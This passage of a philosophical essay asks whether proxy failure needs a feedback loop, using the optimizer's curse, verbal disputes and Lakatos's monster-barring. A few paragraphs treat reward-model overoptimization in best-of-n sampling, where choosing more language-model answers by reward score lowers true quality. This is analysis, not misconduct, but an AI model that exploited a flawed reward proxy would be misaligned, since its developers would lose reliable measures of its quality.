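This challenges step 2, since the clerk does eventually order the poison. But acting on an estimate doesn't make the estimate less accurate. An oil company that bids $123 million for a lease worth $100 million had overestimated its value by $23 million before it bid. The bid turned that error into a loss but didn't increase the error. Likewise, when the clerk's order kills fewer rats than expected, the trial is no more misleading than it was on the day it ended.

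An action can make a measure worse by changing what is measured next. Suppose a robot uses redness to find ripe strawberries. A row has 50 red berries, and 40 of them are ripe, so redness is right 80% of the time. The robot squeezes each red berry, picks it if it is soft and leaves it if it is hard. After it has picked 30 ripe berries, 20 red ones remain, and only 10 of those are ripe. Redness is now right 50% of the time because of the robot's own actions, much as John and colleagues say.

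But the first red berry the robot reached for had an 80% chance of being ripe, and nothing the robot did later could change that. If it had picked one berry and stopped, it would have made redness a slightly worse measure only for a second choice it never made. An action creates a feedback loop only if its effects influence a later choice.

People often choose again. The clerk may hold another trial next year, after the surviving rats have learned to avoid the winning poison. The feedback loop would help explain why next year's choice goes wrong, but not why this year's did. Step 2 therefore still holds when the clerk acts only once.

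### A different kind of failure

Someone could accept the first three steps and still deny that what happens to the clerk is proxy failure. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, describes proxy failure in engineering terms, with a controller that tries to steer a target using a signal that carries information about the target's state. Pernu warns against equating proxy failure with a mere "signal failure", because in proxy failure the target "hacks" the signal for its own benefit. The controller and the target each adjust to the other, forming a feedback loop.

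A tin of poison has no interests and doesn't adjust to the clerk, so in Pernu's terms the clerk has only suffered a signal failure, like someone who mishears a number on a bad phone line.

The psychologist Bruce Burns draws a similar distinction in another commentary on the article by John and colleagues. He writes about heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard question with an easy one. For example, people may judge how common shark attacks are by how easily they can think of one. Doctors can choose a treatment for heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions, about a racing heartbeat, age and blood pressure.

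Burns finds that heuristics meet the complexity condition. A patient's blood pressure can be high for more than one reason, so the rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. But heuristics "do not appear to degrade over time", whereas a proxy under regulatory feedback may start out good and get worse as agents learn to game it. Burns suggests that successful heuristics may avoid this partly because the people involved want the same thing. A hospital and its doctors both want heart patients to live, so the doctors have no reason to game the three questions.

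In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) replied to commentaries on their original article and distinguished two kinds of proxy failure. In closed proxy failure, the proxy "becomes worse because of proxy-based optimization", while in open proxy failure it is poor for reasons unrelated to optimization. They conceded that their original definition had covered only closed failure. They wrote that so many commentators had used the term for both kinds that it seemed better to add the distinction than to insist on the definition.

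The original article supports this account of its intended meaning. It suggests that proxy failure may be best understood as an "out-of-equilibrium" phenomenon, visible while a system is still changing.

Under the wider definition, the authors accept that some proxy failure needs no feedback, because a proxy can be poor before anyone uses it to reward or select. Step 4 therefore holds for proxy failure in general but not for closed failure.

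But the optimizer's curse doesn't clearly fit either category. Choosing a tin doesn't make the clerk's counts worse, so the failure isn't closed. Yet it still depends partly on optimization. If the scores are unbiased, a tin picked at random is worth its score on average, and the disappointment appears only when someone picks the tin with the highest score.

Braganza and colleagues doubt that Burns's heuristics belong in their framework, because a heuristic isn't a single number and they want to keep the link to the mathematics of optimization. That objection doesn't exclude one-shot selection, since death counts, exam marks and reward-model scores are all single numbers.

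### Does it help to rely on the proxy more?

Braganza and colleagues say that the distinction matters because the two kinds of failure can call for opposite remedies. In open failure, "a greater reliance on the proxy may help to achieve the goal", but in closed failure it tends to make things worse. They apply this test to quotas for women and minorities. The commentator Szocik had objected that quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. They reply that this is a reason to use quotas more widely rather than give them up.

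In one-shot selection, relying more on the proxy can mean comparing more options. When value and noise are normal with equal variances, going from 10 options to 100 raises the winner's expected true value from 1.09 to 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Because greater reliance helps, the failure counts as open under the test. It also doesn't meet the definition of closed failure, because the proxy hasn't got worse.

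The test and the definition give different results for best-of-n selection past its peak. In Gans's example, where a reward model gives the highest score to a rare bad answer, the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.743 with one draw, 0.844 with four and 0.741 with 19. Past the peak, comparing more answers lowers expected quality, so the failure is closed according to the test. But neither the reward model's scoring nor the language model that writes the answers has changed. According to the definition, the failure can't be closed, because optimization hasn't made the proxy any worse.

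The test would even put the same reward model in both categories, depending on how many answers the developer already draws. The failure looks open if the developer draws two, because drawing four would give a better result, but closed if the developer draws ten, because drawing 19 would give a worse one.

The two can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a choir admits the best of ten applicants on a sight-reading test, where ability and noise again each have a variance of 1. The winner is worth 1.09. Because the choir uses the test, some applicants then pay for coaching that improves their sight-reading but not their singing. If this raises the variance of the noise to 3, the winner is worth only 0.77. Using the test has made it a worse measure, so this is closed failure by the definition. But if the choir then attracts 100 applicants and takes the top scorer, it gets a singer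 worth 1.25. Relying on the test more still helps, unless the added competition leads to enough extra coaching to raise the variance of the noise above about 9.6.

Closed failure therefore has two features. The proxy gets worse through use, and relying on it more makes outcomes worse. The Hanoi bounty presumably had both features, while the choir's test has only the first and best-of-n past its peak has only the second.

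So checking that nothing has gamed or altered the reward model won't tell a developer whether drawing more answers will help.

### Where is feedback necessary?

Whether one-shot selection fails depends on which yardstick someone applies. The table shows whether each kind of failure requires feedback in the broad sense, meaning selection by score, or in the narrow sense, meaning a loop:

| Yardstick | Is selection by score necessary? | Is a loop necessary? | What can cause it without a loop |
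|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | Yes, if scores are unbiased | No | Noise |
| Shortfall | No | No | Noise, when options differ in value |
| Decline | Yes, by definition | No | Heavy-tailed noise, or noise related to value |
| Harm | Yes, by definition | No | Noise related to value |

A shortfall doesn't require selection by score, because people who ignore the scores usually fall even further short. In the model with normal noise, someone who picks one of ten options at random falls short of the best by 1.54 on average, compared with 0.45 for someone who picks the option with the highest score. Disappointment requires selection by score only if the scores are unbiased. If a seller exaggerates the quality of everything in a shop, a customer who picks at random will be disappointed too.

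None of the four requires a feedback loop, but a loop can make them much larger, as it did for disappointment in the majority vote of random classifiers.

The table doesn't cover closed failure, in which the measure itself gets worse. One-shot selection from a fixed list can't cause that. But closed failure doesn't strictly require a loop, because a poison maker who hears about the trial beforehand can prepare a special tin for it and make the count of dead rats misleading. It does require something to respond to the selection, or to the prospect of it. This is nearly true by definition, because using a measure can't make it worse unless the use changes something.

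### What is left when the words are gone

In a story by the philosopher William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. His companions argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answers that it depends on what they mean by "going round", because the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it.

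In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers uses this story to explain that a dispute is verbal, roughly, if it arises entirely because the two sides disagree about the meaning of some word. To test for this, Chalmers suggests banning the word and seeing whether they can still find something to disagree about. If each side has its own definition, they can give each meaning a separate name.

"Does proxy failure require feedback?" contains two such terms. Replacing each with two of its meanings gives four questions:

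- Does the winner's disappointment require someone to choose by score? Yes, if the scores are unbiased.
- Does the winner's disappointment require a loop? No.
- Can a measure get worse through use if nobody rewards or selects by it? No, if "use" means rewarding or selecting.
- Can a measure get worse through use without a loop? Yes, but only if something responds in advance.

John and colleagues, Pernu, Burns, and Manheim and Garrabrant seem unlikely to reject any of these four answers. If they accept all four, any remaining disagreement about whether feedback is necessary is verbal. Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb with exceptions. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's miss some verbal disputes, but this does not cast doubt on the ones they identify.

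Chalmers also says that a dispute can be partly verbal, and some questions about proxy failure would remain even if nobody used the word "feedback". One is whether measures that people reward usually get worse, which is the main claim of John and colleagues. Another is how much of a particular disappointment comes from selection and how much from people's behavior. Flyvbjerg's team disagrees with Eliasson and Fosgerau about this in the case of cost overruns.

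Words can also have practical consequences, as Chalmers notes of legal terms such as "murder" and "marriage". When projects disappoint, a finance director who has read that proxy failure requires feedback may look for managers who inflated their forecasts, even if none did.

### Barring monsters

Even when a dispute is about words, some redefinitions are less useful than others. *Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, is a dialogue between a teacher and pupils about polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. They conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

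A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is a "monster", not a polyhedron, and offers a definition that excludes it. Delta excludes several more counterexamples the same way. The teacher calls this method "monsterbarring" and describes it as "sometimes deft but always ad hoc redefinition". Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would settle the question and leave nothing to investigate.

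A defender of the feedback condition could similarly redefine its terms. The defender could answer the clerk example by counting the choice of a tin as feedback. If someone then objects that the count of dead rats didn't become a worse measure, the defender could say that failure only means disappointment. After enough of these changes, no example could count against the claim that proxy failure requires feedback, but the claim would contain no information about when proxies fail.

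John and colleagues' original article already described a pressure that makes the proxy worse, so they weren't inventing a new meaning to escape an objection when they restricted their original claim to closed failure. Their reply also widened the term to include open failure, whereas Delta kept narrowing the definition of a polyhedron.

The teacher in the dialogue can also make progress by asking for a counterexample that "even the most restrictive definition would allow". Such a counterexample would have to show harm, the most demanding of the four yardsticks, and the clearest way to rule out a loop is to choose from answers that already exist. Huang and colleagues provide such a case. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of thousands of existing answers made Mistral-7B less accurate than taking a single answer. Someone can deny that this is proxy failure without a loop only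 by requiring that the measure itself get worse.

The philosopher Gregory Currie describes a further lesson from Lakatos, which is to find the hidden assumption that a counterexample violates and add it to the theorem as a condition. The teacher's proof involves cutting one face out of an imagined polyhedron made of thin rubber and stretching the rest flat. The hollow cube can't be stretched flat this way, so the theorem should cover only polyhedra that can. The hollow cube can still count as a polyhedron.

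The argument of John and colleagues also has an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that something can respond to the feedback. Written out in full, their claim would be that a proxy tends to become a worse guide to the goal when three things are true:

- People reward or select by the proxy.
- Many causes raise the proxy without serving the goal.
- The options, the agents or the measure can respond.

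This version explains why the clerk's trial didn't make the count of dead rats a worse measure. The tins couldn't respond, whether or not the clerk gave feedback. The choir could test this version by telling a random half of its applicants about the sight-reading test a year in advance and surprising the other half with it on the day. It would select equally strictly from both halves, then have judges who don't know the test scores listen to every applicant sing. If the claim is right, the scores should predict singing quality less well among the applicants who knew about the test. If the scores predict it equally well in both halves, selection by itself would be the better explanation for any disappointment with the singers the choir admits.
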